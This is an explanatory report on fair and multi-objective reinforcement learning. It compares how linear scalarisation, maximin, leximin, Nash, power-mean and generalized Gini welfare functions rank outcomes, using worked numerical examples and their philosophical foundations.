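# Nonlinear social welfare functions in fair and multi-objective reinforcement learning

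## Rewards for several people and the limits of adding them up

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A social welfare function, a concept from economics, turns a list of numbers, one per person, into a single number for ranking outcomes. In fair reinforcement learning, designers keep a separate reward for each person the agent's actions affect and train the agent to maximise a welfare function of those rewards. The function is nonlinear if it is not a weighted sum with fixed weights. Most of the subject's difficulties and most of its appeal come from this nonlinearity.

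### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each such transition, and a probability distribution over starting states. For a delivery van, the state might record where the van is and which parcels are waiting. An action sends the van to a district, traffic makes the outcome uncertain, and each delivered parcel brings a reward of 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

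A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may randomise, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy may also randomise, but it depends only on the current state. Each run of a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of the run is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The return varies by chance from run to run, so the value of a policy is defined as its expected return. The agent's usual task is to find the policy with the highest value. Instead of discounting, a designer can use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or the long-run average per step. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the environment does not determine this choice.

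With a single discounted reward, some optimal policy is always stationary and deterministic. Algorithms can find it using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) stress in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the equation works only because the return is a sum.

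Now suppose the van serves two districts and the company keeps a tally for each. A parcel delivered in the north brings the reward (1, 0), and one delivered in the south brings (0, 1). With the rest of the model unchanged, the result is a multi-objective Markov decision process. The components of the reward can stand for anything. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir whose operator cares about electricity, irrigation and the risk of floods. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most work on multi-objective optimisation dealt with criteria of this kind, and proposed letting each component represent the welfare of one user or stakeholder, such as the drivers waiting in one lane at a traffic light. In this report, a *beneficiary* is a person or group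 with its own reward component.

Return and value then become vectors. The return vector holds each beneficiary's rewards added up over one run, and the value vector V = (V₁, …, Vₙ) is the expected return vector under a given policy. Two value vectors often cannot be ranked, since one policy may serve the north better and the south worse. A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every beneficiary and strictly better for at least one, and this is the only uncontroversial comparison. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. Such a policy can give everything to one beneficiary, so Pareto optimality, as Weng notes, has nothing to do with fairness.

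So the designer needs a rule for turning the vector into a number. The simplest is linear scalarisation, in which the designer fixes weights w₁, …, wₙ in advance and maximises w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ.

### Three sums

The ordinary objective adds things up three times: over time (the steps of a run), over chance (the runs a policy might produce) and over people (the weighted components). All three operations are linear, and linear operations can trade places. Writing E for the expected value, t for the step and i for the beneficiary,

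Σᵢ wᵢ E( Σₜ γᵗ rᵢₜ ) = E( Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢₜ ).

On the left side of the identity, the designer calculates each beneficiary's expected return over a whole run, then applies the weights. On the right side, the designer applies the weights to the reward vector at every step, which leaves an ordinary problem with one reward. Grand-Clément, and Roijers and colleagues, conclude that any standard algorithm will solve it. The identity also means that an engineer who gives the van one point per parcel, whoever receives it, has in effect chosen equal weights.

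If the function that combines rewards across people is nonlinear, it matters whether it is applied before or after adding rewards over time. Suppose an undiscounted run has two steps, with rewards (3, 0) and then (0, 3), and welfare is the smaller of the two components. Adding over time first gives (3, 3) and a welfare of 3, while applying the function at each step and then adding gives 0 + 0 = 0. The average of the two components, which is linear, is 3 in either order. The order also matters when averaging over random outcomes. If a coin toss decides whether a run ends with a return of (3, 0) or (0, 3), the expected return vector is (1.5, 1.5), which has a welfare of 1.5, although every run has a welfare of 0.

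Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) state in *It's a matter of timescale* that the same policy is optimal whether a linear function is applied to each step's reward, each run's return or the expected return, but that with a nonlinear function the optimal policy may differ among the three. Anyone who uses a nonlinear welfare function therefore has to say which of these quantities it applies to.

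A nonlinear welfare function also makes the best policy harder to compute. The scalarised return is no longer a sum of per-step rewards, so the Bellman equation does not apply directly, and the best policy may have to randomise or depend on what each beneficiary has already received.

Some researchers doubt that reward vectors are needed at all. Roijers and colleagues trace this doubt to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. They accept that a conversion to one reward may exist, but argue that it may be useless in practice because, if the conversion is nonlinear, the single reward can depend on the entire history. The state must then include that history, and the number of states can grow too large for the problem to be solved.

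### What no choice of weights can select

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with summing rewards by comparing two policies for two beneficiaries. One yields (10, 0) and the other (4, 4). With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 10 against 8. A utilitarian who trusts the numbers may accept this result, but it is wrong for anyone who thinks that two extra units do not justify leaving the second beneficiary with nothing.

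Changing the weights solves the problem when these are the only two policies. If the first beneficiary has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policy (10, 0) scores 10w and the policy (4, 4) always scores 4, so any w below 0.4 selects the balanced policy. Now suppose there is a third policy, (0, 10), which favours the second beneficiary just as heavily.

| Weight w on the first beneficiary | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (0, 10) | Score of (4, 4) |
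|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The balanced policy does not come first for any w, because it beats (10, 0) only when w is below 0.4 and beats (0, 10) only when w is above 0.6. Yet neither of the other two policies dominates it.

The reason is visible on a plot of the three points, with the first beneficiary's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. All outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set only its slope. Maximising the score means moving the line away from the origin until it reaches the last attainable point. The components of every point on the segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) add up to 10. Those of (4, 4) add up to 8, so it lies closer to the origin than the segment does, and the moving line always passes it before reaching at least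 one end of the segment.

Nonlinear functions do not have this limitation. The smaller component is 0, 0 and 4 for the three policies, and the product of the components is 0, 0 and 16, so maximizing either one selects (4, 4).

Weighted sums can still give fair results in some problems. If the balanced policy had yielded (6, 6), it would have lain beyond the segment, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. Whether a weighted sum can select a balanced policy depends on the shape of the attainable set, which a designer seldom knows beforehand.

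In the table, raising the neglected beneficiary's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing, but past 0.5 that beneficiary gets everything and the previously favoured one gets nothing. Fan and colleagues open with an imagined logistics company that has this problem. Its agent maximises completed deliveries, and the total rises, but customers in some places complain of worse service. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, but then other customers go without.

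Fan and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords, with a separate reward component for each. When all three were worth the same, the agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect the swords. When they rescaled the reward for swords to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. In a second simulation, of a taxi with several routes to serve, they searched over a grid of weights and concluded that no weights would lead the taxi to earn reward on every route. A grid search cannot strictly prove that, and both simulations are very simple. But the result fits the geometry, since a taxi that serves all the routes in turn has to drive a long loop and so carries fewer passengers than one that repeats a short trip.

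Hayes and colleagues criticise the common practice of writing a single reward, training, looking at the behaviour, then adjusting the reward and training again. They call this process semi-blind because the engineer tries only a few of the possible trade-offs, and doubling the reward for electricity, for example, need not double the electricity produced. They also object that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide.

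### The effect of lotteries and turn-taking

The literature appears to disagree about which Pareto-optimal outcomes linear scalarisation can reach, but the claims concern different sets of policies. Weng states that no choice of weights can reach Pareto-optimal outcomes off the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by joining the extreme points with straight edges. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats it as well established that linear scalarisation recovers only the convex parts of the Pareto-optimal set. But according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), linear scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal policy once policies may randomise.

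If the agent tosses a fair coin before each run and follows the (10, 0) policy on heads and the (0, 10) policy on tails, its value vector is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both beneficiaries. Biased coins give every other point on the segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Grand-Clément proves more generally that when policies may randomise and all the rewards come from the same environment, the attainable value vectors form a polytope, a convex solid with flat sides. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic stationary policy. Because the solid is convex and has flat sides, every Pareto-optimal point on it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights.

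A weighted sum may rank an even split highest only in a tie. With equal weights, the reward pairs (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all have the same score, and any shift in the relative weights makes (10, 0) or (0, 10) the winner, so no weights make (5, 5) the only winner. An algorithm that searches for a deterministic policy will return one of the two lopsided policies. Maximizing the product of the components does select (5, 5), which scores 25, compared with 21 for (7, 3) and 0 for (10, 0) and (0, 10).

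The option (4, 4) can still matter even when a coin flip is available. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where choosing by lot may be inappropriate. The coin flip also yields (5, 5) only on average, since in every run one beneficiary gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

Taking turns can sometimes replace a coin flip. An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by D. J. White has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At γ = 0.9, always taking the balanced action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy is not stationary, because its choice of action depends on whose turn it is.

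### Where the field came from

The nonlinear welfare functions that recur in this research are maximin, leximin, Nash welfare, the power means and generalized Gini welfare. They predate their use in machine learning. Fan and colleagues take Nash welfare from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem and from work on fair division, the study of how to share goods among people with different preferences. Weng draws on the political philosophy of John Rawls and on welfare economics, where John Weymark published his generalized Gini indices in 1981.

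The multi-objective decision process has a separate history. The survey by Roijers and colleagues cites planning methods from 1977 and 1980, and White had shown by 1982 that stationary policies may fall short with several objectives. Fairness came into this work late. A 2013 paper by Perny, Weng and two co-authors added the requirement that a smaller gap between two components is better if the total stays the same. When Weng proposed in 2019 to train agents on fair welfare functions, the only related work he knew of in reinforcement learning dealt with bandits, problems with no changing state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options.

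## How maximin, Nash, power-mean and Gini welfare rank outcomes

Suppose an agent's actions affect three people, Ida, Jon and Kim, and the agent can bring about one of three outcomes:

A = (1, 9, 20), B = (4, 8, 12), C = (5, 5, 5).

The numbers are what Ida, Jon and Kim get, in that order. They could be a value vector or the return vector of a single run, since a welfare function applies to both in the same way.

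The totals are 30, 24 and 15, so the sum ranks A first. So does the average, because the number of people is fixed. The argument for the sum is that a unit of wellbeing matters equally whoever receives it. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a demon who designs a society and an angel who then banishes him to live in it. If the angel picks his place at random, the demon's expected wellbeing is the average over all the places, so he does best to choose A. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) defended utilitarian ethics in a similar way in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*. He imagines people choosing moral principles without knowing their own position in society, and assumes that they maximise expected utility.

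The standard objection to the sum is that it permits sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) reject the sum for this reason in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. Ida gets 1 under A and would get 4 under B, but the sum ranks A higher. A utilitarian can answer that moving from A to B gives Ida 3 units and takes 9 from Jon and Kim, whose losses are just as real. He can add that money and goods usually do more for people who have little, so a sum of wellbeing often favours spreading resources anyway. This second answer works only if the rewards measure wellbeing, which a count of delivered parcels does not. Even then, a moral disagreement remains about whether a unit of wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone with less.

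### Three requirements

Siddique and colleagues ask three things of a fair solution, drawing partly on a 2004 book by the economist Hervé Moulin.

*Pareto efficiency* requires the chosen outcome to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Maximizing a welfare function guarantees this if the function rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, a condition that Sakamoto (2024) calls strong Pareto in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*. A function that is guaranteed to rise only when everybody gains meets a weaker condition, and maximizing it may select an outcome where someone could still gain without anyone losing.

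*Anonymity* means that welfare doesn't depend on who gets which number, so (1, 9, 20) and (20, 1, 9) must have the same welfare. A weighted sum with unequal weights is not anonymous. The requirement makes sense only if the designer has no reason to favour one beneficiary from the start, which Siddique and colleagues simply assume.

The *Pigou-Dalton principle* concerns transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one. For example, moving 2 units from Kim to Ida in outcome A gives (3, 9, 18). The total is still 30 and Kim still has the most, but the gap between them is smaller. The strict version, which Siddique and colleagues and Fan and colleagues use, requires such a transfer to raise welfare. The weak version, which Cousins and colleagues and Sakamoto use, requires only that it not lower welfare. The plain sum satisfies only the weak version, because a transfer doesn't change the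 total. Readers therefore need to know which version is meant when a function is said to satisfy the principle.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, require concavity instead, meaning that the welfare of a blend of two outcomes must be at least as high as the same blend of their welfares. With anonymity, this implies the weak Pigou-Dalton principle. Outcome A and its mirror image (20, 9, 1) have equal welfare by anonymity, so concavity means that no blend of them is worse than A. A blend of 90% A and 10% mirror image is (2.9, 9, 18.1), which is A after a transfer of 1.9 from Kim to Ida. Any transfer that narrows a gap is a blend of this kind. The class that Tu and colleagues define also includes the plain average, so a function in the class may be insensitive to distribution.

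A useful normalisation requires welfare to equal c when everyone gets c. A score of 7 then means that the outcome is as good as one in which everyone gets 7. Maximin and the power means have this property, and so does Gini welfare when its weights add up to 1.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin welfare is the smallest component:

W(v) = min(v₁, …, vₙ).

Under maximin, A scores 1, B scores 4 and C scores 5, so C ranks first. The idea goes back to Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group.

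Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a criterion of distributive equity is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. In the story of Cousins and colleagues, an angel who always assigns the demon the worst place would lead him to maximin. This makes maximin look like extreme caution in a gamble, and Harsanyi attacked it as that kind of decision rule. Rawls promises reasons for the equity criterion that do not depend on the decision rule. One argument that involves no gamble starts from equal shares, because nobody deserves to be born with fewer talents or into a poorer family. People may then depart from equality as long as this does not harm those who end up with least. The worst-off therefore have a veto, which is a reason to give them absolute priority.

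Maximin fails strong Pareto. It scores (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) equally, so an agent could choose the first even though the second leaves nobody worse off. It also satisfies only the weak version of the Pigou-Dalton principle. Moving 5 units from Kim to Jon turns A into (1, 14, 15), but the minimum stays at 1.

Leximin removes both defects. It sorts each outcome's components from worst to best, written v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎ for outcome v. Outcome u is better than v if u has the higher value at the lowest rank where they differ, so (5, 9, 9) beats (5, 5, 5) at the second rank. Shenoy and Martin trace this version to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the rule compares the second worst-off group once the position of the worst-off is settled, and so on up to the best-off.

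The drawback of leximin is that a tiny drop in the lowest value can reverse its ranking. It ranks (5, 100, 100) above (5, 5, 5), but (4.999, 100, 100) below (5, 5, 5). No continuous function can reproduce this jump, and no real-valued function of any kind can represent leximin over all possible vectors, so a learning algorithm that maximises a single number can only approximate it.

Leximin is also open to the main objection to maximin. Cousins and colleagues point out that the agent may serve only beneficiaries who are difficult or impossible to satisfy. Suppose that Ida has an illness that treatment barely relieves, and that the agent can replace A = (1, 9, 20) with (1.1, 2, 2). Maximin and leximin both favour the change, even though Ida gains only 0.1 units while Jon loses 7 and Kim loses 18. Harsanyi similarly thought Rawls's theory unacceptable because it would force society to discriminate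 against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, including good health or artistic talent.

Rawls's restrictions on the principle offer a reply to this objection. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, alongside equal liberties and equality of opportunity, and he compared typical members of whole groups, so one patient with an intractable illness would not determine a country's policy. This reply fits some uses in machine learning better than others. Cousins and colleagues have racial, gender or religious groups in mind as beneficiaries, and the typical member of a group that size can usually gain something. If each component of the reward instead belongs to a single customer of a delivery firm, maximin compares individuals rather than groups, and the objection applies in full.

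### Nash welfare and the power means

Nash welfare is the geometric mean:

W(v) = (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ)^(1/n).

The products for A, B and C are 180, 384 and 125, and the geometric means are 5.65, 7.27 and 5, so B comes first. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, Nash welfare gives equal weight to equal *proportional* changes. Doubling one person's value exactly offsets halving another's. The move from A to B multiplies Ida's value by 4, Jon's by 8/9 and Kim's by 3/5. The product of these factors is about 2.13, which is above 1, so the move increases Nash welfare.

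Nash welfare is appealing mainly because it accounts for both the total and the distribution without putting an arbitrary-looking weight on either. Fan and colleagues also note that rescaling one beneficiary's rewards does not change the ranking.

Nash welfare belongs to a larger family. For p ≤ 1 and p ≠ 0, the power mean is

Wₚ(v) = ( (v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum.

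| p | A = (1, 9, 20) | B = (4, 8, 12) | C = (5, 5, 5) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 10.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 1/2 | 7.98 | 7.64 | 5.00 | A |
| 0 (Nash) | 5.65 | 7.27 | 5.00 | B |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.58 | 6.55 | 5.00 | B |
| −4 | 1.32 | 5.17 | 5.00 | B |
| −5 | 1.25 | 4.95 | 5.00 | C |
| −∞ (maximin) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |

The parameter p sets how much priority the poorer person gets. If one person has half as much as another, a small gain counts 2^(1−p) times as much when it goes to the poorer person. This factor is 1 for the average, 2 for Nash welfare, 4 for the harmonic mean, 32 at p = −4 and 64 at p = −5. C overtakes B only when the poorer person gets very strong priority, so maximin is more than a mild correction to the sum.

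Economists use this family to measure income inequality. In 1970, Anthony Atkinson proposed calculating the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. This income is a power mean, and Atkinson's index is the proportion by which it falls below the average. For p = 0, the index is about 44% for A, 9% for B and zero for C. An equal distribution with an average about 44% lower would therefore be as good as A.

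Research on communication networks uses the same family under the name *alpha-fairness*. Its objective is

Σᵢ vᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, and Σᵢ log vᵢ for α = 1.

With p = 1 − α, the α-fair objective ranks any fixed set of outcomes exactly as the power mean does. Setting α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives Nash welfare, and large values of α approach maximin. At α = 2 the objective is minus the sum of the reciprocals, about −1.16 for A, −0.46 for B and −0.60 for C, so B ranks first, as it does under the harmonic mean. The two forms can produce different rankings when welfare is averaged over random outcomes, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. The choice within the family matters less when outcomes are nearly equal. In a simulated fleet of ten taxis, one policy that Tu and colleagues trained scored 72.18 on the average, 72.16 on the geometric mean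 and 70.64 on a Gini function.

If everyone has a positive value, every power mean with p < 1 satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the strict Pigou-Dalton principle. Fan and colleagues state the Pigou-Dalton result for all p < 1 without requiring positive values, but the requirement is necessary when p ≤ 0. For example, the Nash welfare of (0, 2, 8) is 0, and it remains 0 after a transfer that yields (0, 5, 5). Strong Pareto also fails, because (0, 9, 20) ties with (0, 1, 1). Both rank below (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), where everyone gets almost nothing.

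Nash welfare can change sharply when a value is near zero. For example, it is 0 for (0, 9, 20) but 0.56 for (0.001, 9, 20). Cousins and colleagues describe the same problem for every power mean with p from 0 up to but not including 1, where no fixed bound limits how much welfare can change for a given change in the values. A learning agent only estimates these values, so a tiny error in the worst-off person's value can cause a large error in welfare. The error in Gini welfare, by contrast, is never larger than the largest error in any one value.

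Nash welfare ranks any outcome that leaves someone with nothing last. This is arguably right when the agent can give everyone something, and the best outcome then contains no zeros. But if one beneficiary gets zero whatever the agent does, all outcomes tie. A common repair adds a small constant to every value before multiplying, but the size of the constant can decide the result. With 0.01 added to each value, (0, 9, 20) beats (1, 1, 1) by 1.80 to 1.03, but with 0.001 added, it loses by 0.18 to 1.00. A designer can also maximise the number of people above zero first and the product of their values second, or choose a power mean with p between 0 and 1, where a single zero does not reduce welfare to zero. Each repair gives up some of the simplicity that makes the product attractive.

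### Generalized Gini welfare

The third approach, which Weymark (1981) set out in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, keeps the weighted sum but attaches the weights to ranks:

W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1.

With weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), A scores 6.00, B scores 6.29 and C scores 5.00. With (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), A scores 6.83, B scores 6.67 and C scores 5.00. Both sets of weights look reasonable, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Compared with A, B has 3 units more at the bottom rank, 1 less in the middle and 8 less at the top, so B scores higher exactly when 3w₁ > w₂ + 8w₃.

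Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives maximin. If each weight is many times larger than the next, the function approximates leximin. Weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 are enough to rank C above B, by 5.00 to 4.44. Siddique and colleagues require positive, strictly decreasing weights. With such weights, Gini welfare satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the strict Pigou-Dalton principle.

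The sorting step looks awkward for computation, since the order changes with the policy. But it can disappear from the formula:

W(v) = the minimum, over all permutations σ of the weights, of w_σ(1)v₁ + w_σ(2)v₂ + … + w_σ(n)vₙ.

For A, the six ways of assigning the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to Ida, Jon and Kim give weighted sums of 6.00, 7.57, 8.29, 11.00, 13.00 and 14.14. The smallest, 6.00, comes from giving Ida the largest weight and Kim the smallest, as sorting would. Gini welfare is therefore the minimum of several ordinary weighted sums. A minimum of linear functions is concave and piecewise linear, which makes Gini welfare easier to optimise than its definition suggests.

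Gini welfare is named after the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality. For three people, weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 make welfare equal to the average multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0.42 for A and 0.22 for B, so A scores 5.78 and B scores 6.22.

| Function | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Strict Pigou-Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | yes | yes | no |
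| Maximin | no | yes | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes |
| Power mean, 0 < p < 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash welfare and p < 0 | if nobody has zero | yes | if nobody has zero |
| Gini with positive, strictly decreasing weights | yes | yes | yes |

Sakamoto argues for Gini welfare as a middle ground between the sum, which ignores distribution, and leximin, which ignores losses of overall welfare and is discontinuous. Gini welfare is continuous and responds to distribution. It also works when some utilities are zero.

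The objection to Gini welfare is that somebody has to justify the weights, including why the worst-off person should count exactly twice as much as the next. The weights also depend only on people's rank, not on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose Ida has 1 and Kim has 20, as in A, while Jon's value varies between theirs. With the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, an extra unit for Ida counts twice as much as one for Jon, whether Jon has 3 or 18. Under Nash welfare, a small gain for Ida counts 3 times as much as the same gain for Jon if he has 3, and 18 times as much if he has 18.

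The objection has a partial answer, which is that many comparisons do not depend on the weights. Each outcome has a series of running totals, where the first is what the poorest person has, the second is what the poorest two have together, and so on. The totals are 1, 10, 30 for A; 4, 12, 24 for B; and 5, 10, 15 for C. Gini welfare for three people is a weighted sum of these totals, with weights w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃. None of these weights is negative, so if one outcome is at least as high as another in every total, no choice of Gini weights can rank it lower. A standard result extends this to every welfare function that is anonymous and concave and never falls when someone gains, which includes the power means. For example, the transfer from Kim to Ida produced (3, 9, 18), with totals of 3, 12 and 30, so no such function ranks it below A.

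The cumulative totals of A, B and C, counted from the poorest person up, cross in every pairing. For example, B has a higher total than A for the poorest person and the poorest two, but a lower total for all three. Reasonable welfare functions therefore disagree about how to rank these outcomes, and in such cases the choice of weights, or of p, needs to be justified. People tend to notice this less with the power means because p = 0 has a famous name, Nash welfare.

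### Priority and equality

Sakamoto gives an example with four people that separates Gini welfare from the other functions. The poorest has a weight of 0.7 and the rest have 0.1 each. Compare

(10, 20, 90, 100) with (8, 30, 90, 100).

The last two people get the same either way. Gini welfare is 28.0 for the first outcome and 27.6 for the second, so the first is better. Now suppose that the last two people have 1 and 0 instead:

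(10, 20, 1, 0) and (8, 30, 1, 0).

The scores are 3.1 and 3.9, so the second outcome is better. The ranking has reversed, even though the two people affected by the choice have the same amounts at stake as before. In the first comparison, the person with 10 or 8 was the poorest and had the weight of 0.7. In the second, two others are poorer, so that person's loss of 2 units no longer gets that weight.

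A ranking is *separable* if the levels of unaffected people never change the comparison. Any sum of the form g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ) is separable, because the terms for unaffected people cancel. If g is the square root, the first two people contribute 7.63 in the first outcome and 8.31 in the second, so the second is better whatever the others have. The power means rank fixed outcomes by such sums, so they are separable too. Leximin is also separable, but maximin is not. Suppose Jon and Kim have 5 and 9 in one option and 6 and 7 in another. Maximin ranks the second option higher when Ida has 100, but ranks the two equally when she has 1.

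Separability distinguishes two moral views. The *Priority View*, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms. He compared this to the way people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. An egalitarian, by contrast, holds that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Because this view concerns relations between people, the well-being of those unaffected by a choice can matter to an egalitarian.

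Cousins and colleagues call both the power means and the Gini family prioritarian because both give more weight to a gain for a disadvantaged group than to the same gain for a better-off one. In Parfit's stricter sense, only the separable functions qualify. The distinction matters because egalitarians face what Parfit called the levelling-down objection, that if inequality is bad in itself, taking from the better-off is in one way an improvement even when nobody gains. Gini welfare equals the average minus a measure of inequality, which is 4.00 for A with the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Cutting Jon and Kim down to Ida's level gives (1, 1, 1) and reduces the inequality term to zero, but the average falls from 10 to 1 and welfare from 6 to 1. With positive weights, levelling down never raises Gini welfare, but the fall in inequality still counts as a gain in the formula, which a strict prioritarian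 would reject.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that the Priority View misses the moral difference between a decision that affects one person and a decision that sets several people's interests against each other. They argue that a person may reasonably take a risk for her own expected benefit, even where extra weight on her worst result would forbid it. Parfit (2012) replies to them in *Another defence of the priority view*, where he also discusses that difference and what prioritarians should say when the effects of an act are uncertain.

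Sakamoto gives a new proof of a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers about rankings that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and invariance. Invariance means that the ranking doesn't change if everyone's value is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added. Only three kinds of ranking satisfy all four conditions. One follows the sum wherever the totals differ, one is leximin, and one is leximin's reverse, which puts the best-off first. Any compromise between the sum and leximin, beyond using one to break the other's ties, must therefore drop a condition. Gini welfare drops separability. If separability is required only for people who keep both the same rank and the same level, and the ranking must also be continuous and satisfy the weak Pigou-Dalton principle, then only Gini welfare with positive weights qualifies. The power means between the average and maximin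 keep full separability as long as nobody has zero, but they drop invariance, because adding the same constant to everyone's value can reverse how they rank two outcomes.

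## What the reward numbers must mean

Maximin ranks C = (5, 5, 5) above A = (1, 9, 20) because Ida's 1 under A is lower than anybody's 5 under C. This assumes that Ida and Jon are equally well off when each has a 5. Engineers writing a reward function seldom have to think about that. They pick a unit, such as parcels, minutes or customer survey stars, and decide what counts as zero. Neither choice affects the best policy when there is a single reward and all runs have the same length, but either can change who gets served when there are several beneficiaries.

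### Two changes to Ida's numbers

Suppose the engineer records Ida's rewards in a unit ten times smaller, so that her numbers grow tenfold. A, B and C become (10, 9, 20), (40, 8, 12) and (50, 5, 5). Ida's outcomes are the same, but maximin now ranks A first, because its lowest value is 9, compared with 8 for B and 5 for C. The sum no longer favors A, and B and C tie for first at 60. Nash welfare still selects B, because all three products grow tenfold, to 1,800, 3,840 and 1,250.

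Now suppose she adds 10 to Ida's original numbers instead. This can easily happen by accident, because with γ = 0.9 and an endless run, an extra reward of 1 at every step adds exactly 10 to the return. The outcomes become (11, 9, 20), (14, 8, 12) and (15, 5, 5). Every total rises by 10, so the sum still selects A. But Nash welfare now selects A instead of B, since the products are 1,980, 1,344 and 375. Going from A to B now raises Ida's value by about a quarter instead of quadrupling it, which is no longer enough to make up for what Jon and Kim lose.

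| Change to the numbers | Sum | Maximin | Gini (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B | B |
| Ida's times 10 | B and C tie | A | B | B |
| Ida's plus 10 | A | A | A | A |
| Everyone's times 10 | A | C | B | B |
| Everyone's plus 10 | A | C | B | A |
| Everyone's squared | A | C | A | B |

Gini welfare happens to choose B again in the second row, but the tenfold change reverses its ranking of A and C. A's score rises from 6.00 to 10.86, and C's rises from 5.00 to 11.43.

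### Levels, differences and ratios

Economists have a method for stating what a ranking assumes about its numbers. It grew out of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which showed that if we know only the order in which each person ranks three or more options, no rule for combining these orders meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced each person's order with a numerical welfare function and asked how much of the numerical detail carries information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares this to measuring the same lengths in centimetres or inches, which changes only the numbers. Sen's method lists the changes to the numbers that leave the information intact, and requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same under all of them.

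| Function | What the numbers must express | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin | who is worse off than whom | the same increasing function for everyone |
| Sum | whose gain or loss is larger | one multiplier for all, any constant added for each person |
| Gini | both of the above | one multiplier and one added constant for all |
| Power means with 0 < p < 1 or p < 0 | both, and a meaningful zero | one multiplier for all |
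| Nash | ratios within each person's values, and a meaningful zero | a separate multiplier for each person |

All the multipliers are positive, and the last two rows assume positive values.

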